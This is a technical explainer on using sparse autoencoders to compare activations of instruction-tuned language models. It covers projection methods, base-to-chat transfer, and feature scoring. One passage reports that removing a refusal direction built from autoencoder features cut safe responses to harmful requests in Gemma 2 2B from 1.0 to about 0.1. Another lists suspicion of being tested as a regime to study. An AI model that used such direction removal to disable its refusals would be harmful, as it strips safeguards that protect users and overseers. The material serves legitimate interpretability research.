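# Sparse autoencoder feature analysis of instruction-tuned language models: what layer-wise projections can and cannot show about model regimes

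## What does it mean to project a model's activations onto sparse autoencoder features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a single number seldom has a meaning a person could name. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few items from a very large catalogue. Many items respond to something recognisable, such as legal terms or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers have built SAEs for models as small as Pythia-70M and as large as GPT-4.

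Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to compare a chat model's activations on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. They record the activations at each layer and look for features that differ between the sets. From these differences, they may conclude that the model was operating differently in the two cases, for example by refusing, reasoning, playing a role, or suspecting a test. The analysis starts with a step that papers tend to call simply "projection", but the word can refer to at least three different calculations, which can give different results on the same data.

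### The vectors

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process every token position (Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, Gemma 3 12B has 48). At each position the model keeps a vector, and each layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is the residual stream, a view of the transformer that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

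$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The formula leaves out layer normalisation and positional embeddings. The attention block uses only positions 1 to $i$, so the vector at the last position is the only one that can depend on the whole text. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. A layer-wise analysis records $x_i^{(l)}$ at several values of $l$.

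A base model, which has had only its main training, continues text. Instruction tuning trains it further to answer requests. An instruction-tuned model takes its input in a chat template, a fixed set of formatting tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Arditi and colleagues read activations at the template tokens after the user's message, where the model has processed the full request and is about to produce the first word of its answer. *COSMIC* (2025), a later study of refusal, uses the last five of these positions and gives a second reason for reading there, which is that the activations carry less of the request's subject matter. The template tokens are also the same for every prompt, so a difference between prompts at a given position can't come from the token there.

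Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran three instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on raw prompts without a template. Their measurements, some of which appear below, therefore describe these models outside their usual input format.

### The autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ with $n$ numbers into a vector $f$ with $M$ numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the usual form:

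$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the SAE's $M$ units is called a feature, whether or not the language model itself computes with such units. The activation of feature $i$ is $f_i(x)$, and its decoder direction $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The feature adds $f_i(x)\,d_i$ to the reconstruction.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small over many millions of activations:

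$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is a sparsity penalty. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly the SAE favours fewer active features over accurate reconstruction. Early SAEs used the L1 penalty, the sum of all the activations. L1 is easy to optimise, but it penalises the size of activations as well as their number, so it pulls every positive activation towards zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give this bias as one reason for dropping L1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the L0 penalty, which counts the active features regardless of how strongly they activate.

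$M$ is much larger than $n$. The SAEs that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* have 32 features per dimension, or 73,728 features for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. SAEs have this many features because of a hypothesis called superposition, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) took as their starting point in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a network could store more than $n$ concepts by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. The concepts would then interfere with one another somewhat, but the interference stays low as long as few of them are present at once. A dictionary of only $n$ directions would be too small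 to list them all. But once $M$ exceeds $n$, some decoder directions must overlap, and this overlap is the main reason why the different calculations called projection give different results.

The function $\sigma$ determines which features are active. It acts on the pre-activation $\pi_i$, entry $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$. ReLU keeps every positive $\pi_i$ and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature, keeps $\pi_i$ unchanged if it reaches that threshold, and otherwise returns zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations in the vector and needs no sparsity penalty, since $k$ fixes the number of active features.

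These rules treat weak pre-activations differently. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a feature whose pre-activation is often slightly positive even when the feature is absent. ReLU keeps these false positives. Lowering the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ would remove them, but it would also shrink the activation when the feature is present. A JumpReLU threshold removes them and leaves large values unchanged. Under TopK, whether a feature is active depends on the other features, so it can be inactive in one set of prompts merely because other features are stronger there. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a hybrid that fixes the total number of active features across a whole batch during training and uses a fixed threshold afterwards, so in an analysis it behaves like a JumpReLU SAE.

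### Three calculations under one name

Suppose a researcher has an activation $x$, a feature with decoder direction $d_i$, and the difference in means $\Delta\mu$, which is the average activation over one set of prompts minus the average over the other. "Projecting onto the feature" may mean computing the encoder activation $f_i(x)$, which is never negative and is zero for most features. It may mean the decoder dot product $x \cdot d_i$, which can have either sign and is almost never exactly zero. Or it may mean the difference cosine,

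$$\cos(\Delta\mu, d_i) = \frac{\Delta\mu \cdot d_i}{\|\Delta\mu\|\,\|d_i\|},$$

which yields one number per feature for the whole comparison and none for an individual prompt.

The dot product is linear, so $\Delta\mu \cdot d_i$ equals the average decoder dot product in one set minus the average in the other. The difference cosine is this value divided by the lengths of $\Delta\mu$ and $d_i$. No such identity relates either quantity to the encoder activation, because $\sigma$ is nonlinear and the encoder and decoder directions may differ. Cunningham and colleagues constrained the two directions to be the same, but the equations above do not.

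A two-dimensional example shows how the decoder dot product and the encoder activation can disagree. Feature 1 has decoder direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has (0.8, 0.6). The encoder uses the same directions with no bias, and feature 2 has a JumpReLU threshold of 1.7. The activation (2, 0) is twice the direction of feature 1. Its dot product with feature 2's decoder direction is 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 1.6, entirely because the two features' directions overlap. The encoder activation of feature 2 is zero because 1.6 is below the threshold. Zero also gives a better reconstruction, since feature 1 alone already gives (2, 0) and adding 1.6 times feature 2 would move the result to (3.28, 0.96).

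| Activation | Decoder dot product with feature 2 | Encoder activation of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | −1.6 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1.6 | 0 |
| (2.2, 0) | 1.76 | 1.76 |

The difference between any two of these activations lies along the horizontal axis, so its cosine with feature 2 is 0.8 or −0.8 however small the difference is. Ranking features by difference cosine would place feature 2 near the top for a comparison of (1, 0) with (2, 0), although the encoder returns zero for that feature on both. Between (2, 0) and (2.2, 0), the dot product rises by only 0.16, while the encoder activation rises from 0 to 1.76. The encoder can also miss a feature that is present. The activation (1.2, 0.9) is 1.5 times the direction of feature 2, but its pre-activation of 1.5 is below the threshold, so the encoder returns zero.

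Researchers sometimes have good reason to prefer the dot product. For *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) searched the base model Gemma 2 2B for features that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. They used dot products with the decoder directions because they expected a direction to encode position whether or not the feature's value cleared the JumpReLU threshold.

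The sign of an activation also matters because ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs all forbid negative values, as Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) point out in *AbsTopK*. An axis with two meaningful ends, such as male and female, must then split into two features or lose one end. Among features active on more than a tenth of all tokens, Sun and colleagues found many such pairs, with nearly opposite decoder directions that together cover a single line. If one set of prompts sits further along such a line than the other, an encoder-based comparison may list one feature that rose and another that fell, and a careless reader will count this one difference as two findings.

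A fourth procedure, which fails badly, is to pass the difference in means through the encoder as though it were an activation. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried it on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They took 340 pairs of prompts about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), computed the mean difference at layer 14, and encoded it with an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection. The two strongest features were number 4888, at 95.04, and number 15603, at 36.34. A vector of zeros gave the same two, at 89.06 and 35.94, so most of both values came from the encoder's bias. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along feature 4888, which a bias of 86.20 cancels. Subtraction removes that component, but the encoder still adds the bias, and rescaling the difference vector does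 not restore the component.

Mayne and colleagues found two further faults in the procedure. First, the encoder sets negative projections to zero, yet 51.2% of the features active on either side of the pairs were more active on the non-corrigible side. Second, because feature directions overlap, some of these negative projections made other features falsely appear active. For example, feature 14004 was strongly active only on non-corrigible prompts, and its cosine with feature 3517 is −0.82. The encoded difference therefore showed feature 3517 as active, although it rarely fired on either kind of prompt.

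They proposed encoding every activation first and subtracting afterwards, but did not test this. The opposite order, subtracting before encoding, is still used. In a supplementary analysis for *PoolBench*, a study of a different topic, Agarwal (2026) encoded difference-in-means directions from three base models to see which features activate most along them.

The difference cosine avoids the bias problem because it does not use the encoder. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) uses it on Gemma 2 models to compare feature directions with mean activation differences for step-by-step reasoning and for following instructions. However, the cosine does not measure feature activity. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that cosines between two decoder directions ignore magnitude and do not test whether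 two features are active on the same tokens. The lack of activity information also limits cosines with a mean difference.

To show that a feature was active in one set of prompts and silent in the other, a researcher needs to run the encoder on the model's real activations. Dot products can be enough to show that the model's state moved along some direction, but only if the researcher compares them with a baseline, because much of a raw value may come from a component that every text shares.

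### From many tokens to one number

A prompt of a hundred tokens yields a hundred values for each feature at each layer, but most comparisons need a single value. The usual choices are the value at the last prompt token, the mean over all tokens, and the maximum. Suppose a feature is 5 on one token in the middle of the prompt and zero on the other 99. The last-token value is 0, the mean is 0.05, and the maximum is 5. A prompt where the feature is 0.05 on every token has the same mean.

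The last token is the only position with access to the whole prompt, which is why *Follow the Features* (2026), a method for choosing training examples by their SAE features, relies on it. But *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the context held at any one position as compressed and filtered, so a feature that was active earlier in the request may not be detectable there. The mean dilutes brief signals, especially in long texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a related problem with weighted averages when harmful content filled a small part of a long context, and switched to selecting the highest-scoring token. The maximum discards how often and where the feature fired. It also tends to rise with length, because more tokens mean more chances of a stray spike, so two sets of prompts can differ in their maxima only because their lengths differ.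 *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a compromise between the mean and the maximum, which takes the highest average over any window of a fixed number of tokens.

Encoder activations also depend on whether we average before or after encoding. Suppose two tokens in the toy model have activations (2, 0) and (2.4, 0). Feature 2's encoder activations are 0 and 1.92, with a mean of 0.96. If we average the two vectors first, we get (2.2, 0), which gives an encoder activation of 1.76. Decoder dot products give 1.76 in either order.

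Most of the evidence on which choice works best comes from probes, which score raw activations along a direction fitted to labelled examples, rather than from SAE features. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Sadeghi and Becker tested three instruction-tuned models, and scoring the last token gave AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.983 for truthfulness and sentiment. Taking the maximum over tokens instead lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10. Taking the mean lowered it by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness and raised it by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment, though none of the sentiment gains remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The maximum was at a disadvantage, as they acknowledge, because they fitted the direction at the last token and then applied it to every token.

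Agarwal compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three base models and found smaller gaps. The average AUROC was 0.770 for the mean, 0.764 for the last token and 0.748 for the maximum. Those averages include several concepts that no rule could detect, some with AUROCs near 0.4, and they may not apply to chat models. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which scores text on environmental, social and governance content, found the last token best for the environmental task and the maximum best for the other two. *Follow the Features* makes one small comparison using SAE features. A model trained on examples chosen by last-token features scored 2.24% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, against 1.96% with mean features. These results don't identify one best rule for every concept. When a result appears under one rule but not another, the difference gives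 some information about where in the prompt the signal is, which readers can't get from a paper that reports only one rule.

### Conditions and regimes

A condition is a set of inputs, or a version of the model, that the experimenter labels before running the model, to compare it with another. For example, Arditi and colleagues compared 128 harmful instructions from safety benchmarks with 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

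A regime is a way of operating that a model is said to be in across many different inputs, and that affects what it does. Researchers infer regimes rather than assigning them in advance. Refusal is a regime if harmful requests on many subjects put the model into a common state that leads it to decline. To study reasoning, researchers might compare the same questions with the model's thinking switched on and off, the kind of contrast that *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) studies with SAEs. For role-play, they might compare prompts with and without an assigned character. For suspicion of being tested, they might compare prompts that resemble a benchmark with prompts that resemble ordinary use.

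In each of these pairs, the label describes the text or the settings, while the claim is about the model. A model can answer a harmful request, or process a benchmark question without representing it as one. Arditi and colleagues' chat models refused nearly all harmful requests and seldom refused harmless ones, so in their data the label nearly always matches the behaviour. A feature that separates the two sets could respond to harmful subject matter, to the coming refusal, or to some difference in style between safety benchmarks and Alpaca, and its activations on those prompts would look much the same in all three cases. Choosing among the three projections cannot settle what would count as a test for a regime.

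## Which autoencoder can be used on an instruction-tuned model?

An SAE learns its features from the activations of one model on one body of text. A researcher studying a chat model can train an SAE on that model's own conversations or reuse one trained on the base model, usually with general text such as web pages. Reuse saves a lot of computing and lets the researcher follow the same feature from the base model into the tuned one. But the SAE may reconstruct chat activations badly, because tuning changed the model's weights and conversations in a chat template look little like the SAE's training text. If so, its features also describe those activations badly, which makes any comparison of prompts less reliable.

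### Public SAEs for chat models

Google offers Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 family. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google's model card for the tuned 4B model, *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT*, lists residual-stream SAEs with roughly 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million features. Each width comes in three sparsity settings, with about 10–20, 30–60 or 60–150 active features per token. Google generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features and the middle sparsity setting.

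The older Gemma Scope covers tuned models much less fully. According to Google's *Gemma Scope* card, the SAEs for the tuned Gemma 2 9B cover only layers 9, 20 and 31 out of 42, with 16,384 or 131,072 features. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) analyses that model with Gemma Scope SAEs at all 42 layers, so the SAEs for at least 39 layers must come from the base model. For the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the paper uses its own SAEs, trained on every layer. A difference between Gemma and the other two models could therefore come from the SAEs.

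*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces Alibaba's SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. They cover the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs layer by layer for the 1.7B and 4B models, and some residual-stream layers for the 8B model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B from the company Goodfire. It has 65,536 features, takes layer 19 activations as input, and was trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million real conversations with chatbots.

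Researchers do not always use the SAE that most closely matches their model. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) applies an SAE trained on chat data to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, however, it uses an SAE trained on the base model at layer 20, although Google has one of the same width trained on the tuned model at that layer. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies an SAE for Llama 3 8B Instruct to a DeepSeek reasoning model as well. Either mismatch may be harmless, but confirming that requires measurement.

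### When a base SAE transfers

Researchers usually measure three things. One is the number of active features per token, which should stay close to its value in training. Another is explained variance, which compares the reconstruction with the crudest possible guess, the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and anything worse than the average activation scores below zero. To measure loss recovered, researchers replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, let the model finish its computation, and see how well it still predicts the next token. Let $L_{\text{clean}}$ be the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstructions, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss with the activations set to zero. Then

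$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained one SAE each for the base and chat versions of three models, at a middle layer. They trained all the SAEs on the Pile, a large collection of general text, so this comparison isolates the change in weights. The table gives results on the Pile for two of the models. "Gemma 2B" here is the first-generation Gemma, not the Gemma 2 2B used in other studies.

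| Model | SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | base | 95 | 68.1% | 98.7% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | base | 126 | 60.9% | 98.9% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | tuned | 101 | 69.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 2B, base | base | 39 | 77.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 2B, tuned | base | 219 | −1,499% | 25.3% |
| Gemma 2B, tuned | tuned | 60 | 79.1% | 99.4% |

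On Mistral, the base SAE works nearly as well as the tuned one when measured by loss, and somewhat worse when measured by explained variance. On Gemma 2B, it fails completely, raising the model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12 and producing reconstructions far worse than using the average activation. Kissane and colleagues trace the failure to the weights, which differ much more between the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2B than in other pairs.

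Loss recovered can be high even when an SAE reconstructs activations poorly. Kissane and colleagues also tested the SAEs on Mistral's own answers to about 50 instructions. The base SAE recovered 97.4% of the loss there, even though the loss tripled from 0.16 to 0.49 and explained variance fell to 49.7%. The percentage stays high because it is measured against the loss with the activations zeroed, which is 12.92, a baseline they call very unrealistic. The tuned SAE, also trained only on the Pile, did only slightly better on these answers, with a loss of 0.46.

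All these figures exclude tokens with unusually large activations, which make up under 1% of the total. In the tuned Mistral, 53% of these were the token that opens a text and 46% were newlines. With them included, the base SAE's explained variance on the Pile drops from 60.9% to 32.2%, and its mean squared error rises from 1,327 to 724,350. This is a concern for anyone who reads activations at template tokens, since many chat templates contain newlines. Kissane and colleagues corrected the problem by training the base SAE on the tuned model for another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a new SAE. This raised explained variance to 65.4% with no tokens removed.

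A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found the same split in models with more specialised tuning. On a Mistral 7B model tuned for mathematics, explained variance fell from 0.68 to 0.58 and the added loss hardly changed. On a Gemma 2B model tuned first for chat and then for Python, explained variance fell from 0.97 to −10.27.

The Gemma case also shows that a failed transfer can look like the discovery of new features. In the base model, 48.1% of the SAE's 16,384 features never fired on the test sample, compared with only 0.1% in the tuned model. Without the reconstruction check, a researcher could have concluded that tuning had activated nearly 8,000 features. In a sample of 100 of them, the highest activation was 1.1, which suggests a slight shift in the activations rather than thousands of new concepts. The project also measured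 the average cosine between base and tuned activations before using any SAE. It was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma, so this measure may be a useful early warning, though two model pairs are limited evidence.

Except for the test on Mistral's answers to instructions, these experiments all used the kind of text the SAE was trained on, so they show the effect of new weights but not how much chat text adds to it. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Feature Drift*, using six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families at three depths each. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the base models, using web text, and measured unexplained variance (one minus explained variance). Giving the base model chat text instead of web text raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the tuned model on the same chat text added another 2–3%. An SAE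 trained on the tuned model with chat text did about 9% better than the base SAE, even with a quarter of the training tokens. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's base training.

So for these models, the unfamiliar text did roughly twice as much damage as the changed weights. An SAE trained on the tuned model but only with web text, like those of Kissane and colleagues, fixes the problem of changed weights but not the larger problem of unfamiliar text.

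### Training on whole conversations

If text matters this much, how an SAE's training data is divided might matter too. Documents are usually joined end to end and cut into equal-length blocks, so a block can begin in the middle of one conversation and end in another. The model's attention then mixes unrelated conversations. In *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) proposed a method, FAST, that puts each conversation in the model's chat template and runs it through the model separately. They compared FAST with block training on the Pile and on the same conversations. They tested seven Llama and Qwen chat models and released 240 SAEs, with 8 or 16 features per dimension.

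The abstract of the June 2025 version gives FAST a "mean squared error of 0.6468" on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, against 5.1985 and about 1.51 for the two baselines. These are not mean squared errors. A footnote explains that all the errors are base-2 logarithms, and the abstract of the later version, *Breaking the Block*, does call them log-scaled. Neither abstract mentions that the figures cover special tokens only, meaning the template's markers, for a ReLU SAE at layer 18. The full results in the later version allow a conversion back to ordinary errors:

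| Training method (Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, layer 18, ReLU) | Error on special tokens | Error on all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks from the Pile | 36.7 | 4.0 |
| Blocks of conversations | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| FAST | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Most of the gain here comes from training on conversations. Keeping each conversation whole helps on special tokens but makes little difference on other tokens. It makes a larger difference with a JumpReLU SAE at the same layer, where FAST's error on all tokens is a fifth of the error from training on blocks of conversations.

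FAST does not always perform best. At layer 4 of Llama 3.2 3B, in the narrower JumpReLU version, its error on all tokens is about 25 times that of the Pile-trained SAE. Li and colleagues also measured how far the reconstructions shift the model's predictions. FAST shifted them least in 11 of 12 settings, but at layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B the SAE trained on blocks of conversations shifted them less, by a factor of about 50 on special tokens. Comparing reconstruction errors is also a problem here because Li and colleagues held the sparsity coefficient fixed across methods, but not the number of active features. An SAE with more active features can reconstruct better for that reason alone.

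To measure feature quality, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each feature from 1 to 5 on how clear a pattern its five top-activating texts showed. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, 21.1% of FAST's features scored 4 or 5, compared with 7.0% for autoencoders trained on blocks of text from the Pile and 10.2% for those trained on blocks of conversations. Both versions of the paper give these figures. The other 78.9% of FAST's features had many exceptions to their pattern or no clear pattern.

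### The base and tuned models as two conditions

Some studies compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model. They run the same text through both and encode the activations with one SAE to find which features activate differently.

Galichin and colleagues did this with web text, keeping only the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth). On these tokens, the base SAE's squared error for the tuned activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the SAE captured something about the tuned model that the base activation lacked. The number of features active in both models was 0.1 to 0.5 times the number active in at least one. If each model had 100 active features, they would share about 18 to 67. Galichin and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly changes when existing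 features fire and does not create new ones, and they call this feature drift.

Galichin and colleagues' main example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They took the 64 features that rose most on harmful requests in the tuned model and combined their decoder directions to approximate the refusal direction, which is the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. The result had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction. The 64 features that rose most in the base model gave 0.34, and only five features were on both lists. Removing the direction built from the tuned model's list reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, while removing the one built from the base model's list reduced it only to about 0.7.

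This is good evidence that old features can describe part of what tuning did, but weaker evidence that tuning added nothing new. A base SAE has no feature for a concept that only the tuned model has, so such a concept can only appear as activity in old features or as reconstruction error. The 64 features left about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. Some of that may belong to old features outside the top 64, but some could be new. The two lists also come from different formats, because the tuned model used its chat template and the base model used a plain one.

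The toy SAE from the previous section shows how a new concept can be mistaken for an old one. Suppose tuning adds a concept with direction (0.6, 0.8), and the tuned model produces the activation (1.2, 1.6). Feature 2, with direction (0.8, 0.6) and threshold 1.7, has a pre-activation of 1.92 and fires, although the concept it tracked in the base model is absent. Feature 1 also fires, at 1.2. Together they reconstruct the activation as about (2.74, 1.15), which is far from the actual value. The feature values alone look like drift, and the problem is visible only in the reconstruction error.

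*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports a larger change. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusals and tool use, and analyzed the results with a Gemma Scope 2 SAE trained on the starting model. Chopra calls that model "base", but it is the instruction-tuned version. The cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning stayed at or above 0.96, but the similarity between the SAE's feature activations fell as low as 0.557, for logical inference at layer 22. The paper's introduction gives 0.509, which does not match its results.

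Chopra argues that because the SAE is frozen, any change in its output "reflects a genuine representational shift". The activations did shift, but the SAE's thresholds can make a small shift look large. In the toy SAE, the inputs (2, 0) and (2.2, 0) point in the same direction, but their feature activations, (2, 0) and (2.2, 1.76), have a cosine of 0.78. To judge whether 0.557 is remarkable, a reader would need the figure for random changes of the same size, and also the reconstruction error after fine-tuning, which Chopra does not report.

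Chopra's other main result is that refusal training disrupts earlier layers than the other tasks do, with 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. However, Chopra collected ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts represent three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

One way to test whether a difference comes from the models or the SAE is to repeat the comparison with an SAE trained on the other model. The Mistral results of Kissane and colleagues include both comparisons for the number of active features. The count rises from 95 in the base model to 126 in the tuned one with the base SAE, and from 72 to 101 with the tuned SAE. Since it rises with both, the fact that the base SAE wasn't trained on the tuned model can't fully explain the increase. But when each model is analyzed with its own SAE, the counts are 95 and 101, so the increase of about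 30 features depends on using the same SAE for both models.

Galichin and colleagues describe two other methods, both from 2025, that can learn features for concepts new to the tuned model. Siddharth and colleagues trained one dictionary on the base and tuned models together and found features specific to the tuned models, such as ones for tool use and apologies. Aranguri and colleagues trained SAEs on the differences between the two models' activations and isolated features tied to refusal.

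### Checks before any comparison

The same doubt applies when the two conditions are sets of prompts for a single model. Harmful requests, role-play scripts or benchmark questions may differ more from the SAE's training text than the prompts they are compared with. A researcher should therefore report reconstruction error and the number of active features separately for each condition, at each layer analysed. Explained variance depends on the error divided by the spread of the activations, so a set of near-identical prompts, which has little spread, will score badly even if the errors are small. Dividing by the spread of the pooled prompts for both conditions avoids this. For the effect on predictions, the absolute increase in loss is more informative than the percentage of loss recovered.

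A further check uses the difference in means directly. Every activation is the sum of its reconstruction and an error, so

$$\Delta\mu = \Delta\hat{\mu} + \Delta e,$$

where $\Delta\hat{\mu}$ is the difference between the average reconstructions and $\Delta e$ is the difference between the average errors. If $\Delta e$ is nearly as long as $\Delta\mu$, most of what separates the conditions lies outside the SAE, and no list of features can account for it. This can happen even when the overall error is small, because the difference between two conditions is often a small part of each activation.

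The SAE's error on template tokens should be reported separately. In a 100-token prompt, the five template tokens at the end are only 5% of the tokens averaged, but they may be the only ones the analysis uses. For the Pile-trained Qwen SAE in the table above, the error on special tokens was nine times the error on all tokens. Larger activations at those positions may explain part of that gap, so the error there should be divided by the variance of the activations at the same positions. If the normalized error is too high, the researcher can read the activations at a position where the SAE works, or train the SAE further on templated conversations from both conditions, although further training can also change what the features respond to.

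## How are the features that separate two conditions found?

Researchers give each feature a score for how much it differs between the two conditions, then rank the features by that score. Two reasonable scoring methods can put entirely different features at the top.

### From prompts to a ranked list

To study refusal, a researcher might collect 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, and set aside half of each before looking at any activations. The two sets should differ only in harmfulness, since features that track any other consistent difference, such as wording or length, will also separate them. The researcher then runs the prompts through the model, encodes the residual stream at the chosen layers and positions, and pools over tokens if there are several. This gives one number per feature for each prompt at each layer. With 65,536 features, the 200 prompts not set aside form a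 table of 200 rows and 65,536 columns at each layer.

The score gives each column a single number, and the researcher sorts the features by it and reads the top few dozen or few hundred. To read a feature, the researcher looks at the texts that activate it most, usually from a large general collection, or at a short label that a language model wrote from those texts. The labels can be badly wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks and found one feature that picked out Italian concepts with an AUROC of 0.989, though its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

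Finally, the researcher scores the chosen features again on the prompts set aside. With 65,536 columns and only 200 rows, some features will separate the sets by chance, and most of those will fail on new prompts. But held-out prompts from the same source as the original ones share their quirks, so prompts from a different source are a harder test. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to classify sentences by whether they contained the phrase "living room". One feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it does not fire on the French phrase.

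### Scores that disagree

Let $z_i$ be the pooled activation of feature $i$ on one prompt. Its averages over conditions A and B are $\bar z_i^A$ and $\bar z_i^B$, its standard deviations are $s_i^A$ and $s_i^B$, and the shares of prompts on which it fires are $q_i^A$ and $q_i^B$. For two sets of equal size, the common scores are:

$$\text{mean difference:}\quad \delta_i = \bar z_i^A - \bar z_i^B$$

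$$\text{Cohen's } d:\quad \frac{\delta_i}{\sqrt{\big((s_i^A)^2 + (s_i^B)^2\big)/2}}$$

$$\text{AUROC:}\quad P(z_i^A > z_i^B) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(z_i^A = z_i^B)$$

$$\text{frequency ratio:}\quad q_i^A / q_i^B$$

Some studies use the frequency difference, $q_i^A - q_i^B$, instead of the ratio. Ties matter for AUROC because most features are zero on most prompts.

Suppose each condition has 100 prompts and we compare three features. The rare feature has the value 20 on five prompts in A and never fires in B. The common feature has the value 1 on 80 prompts in A and on 10 prompts in B. The constant feature fires on every prompt. Its value is 5.3 on half the prompts in A and 5.7 on the other half, and 4.8 on half the prompts in B and 5.2 on the other half.

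| Feature | Mean difference | Cohen's d | AUROC | Frequency difference | Frequency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.525 | 0.05 | infinite |
| Common | 0.7 | 1.98 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 8 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

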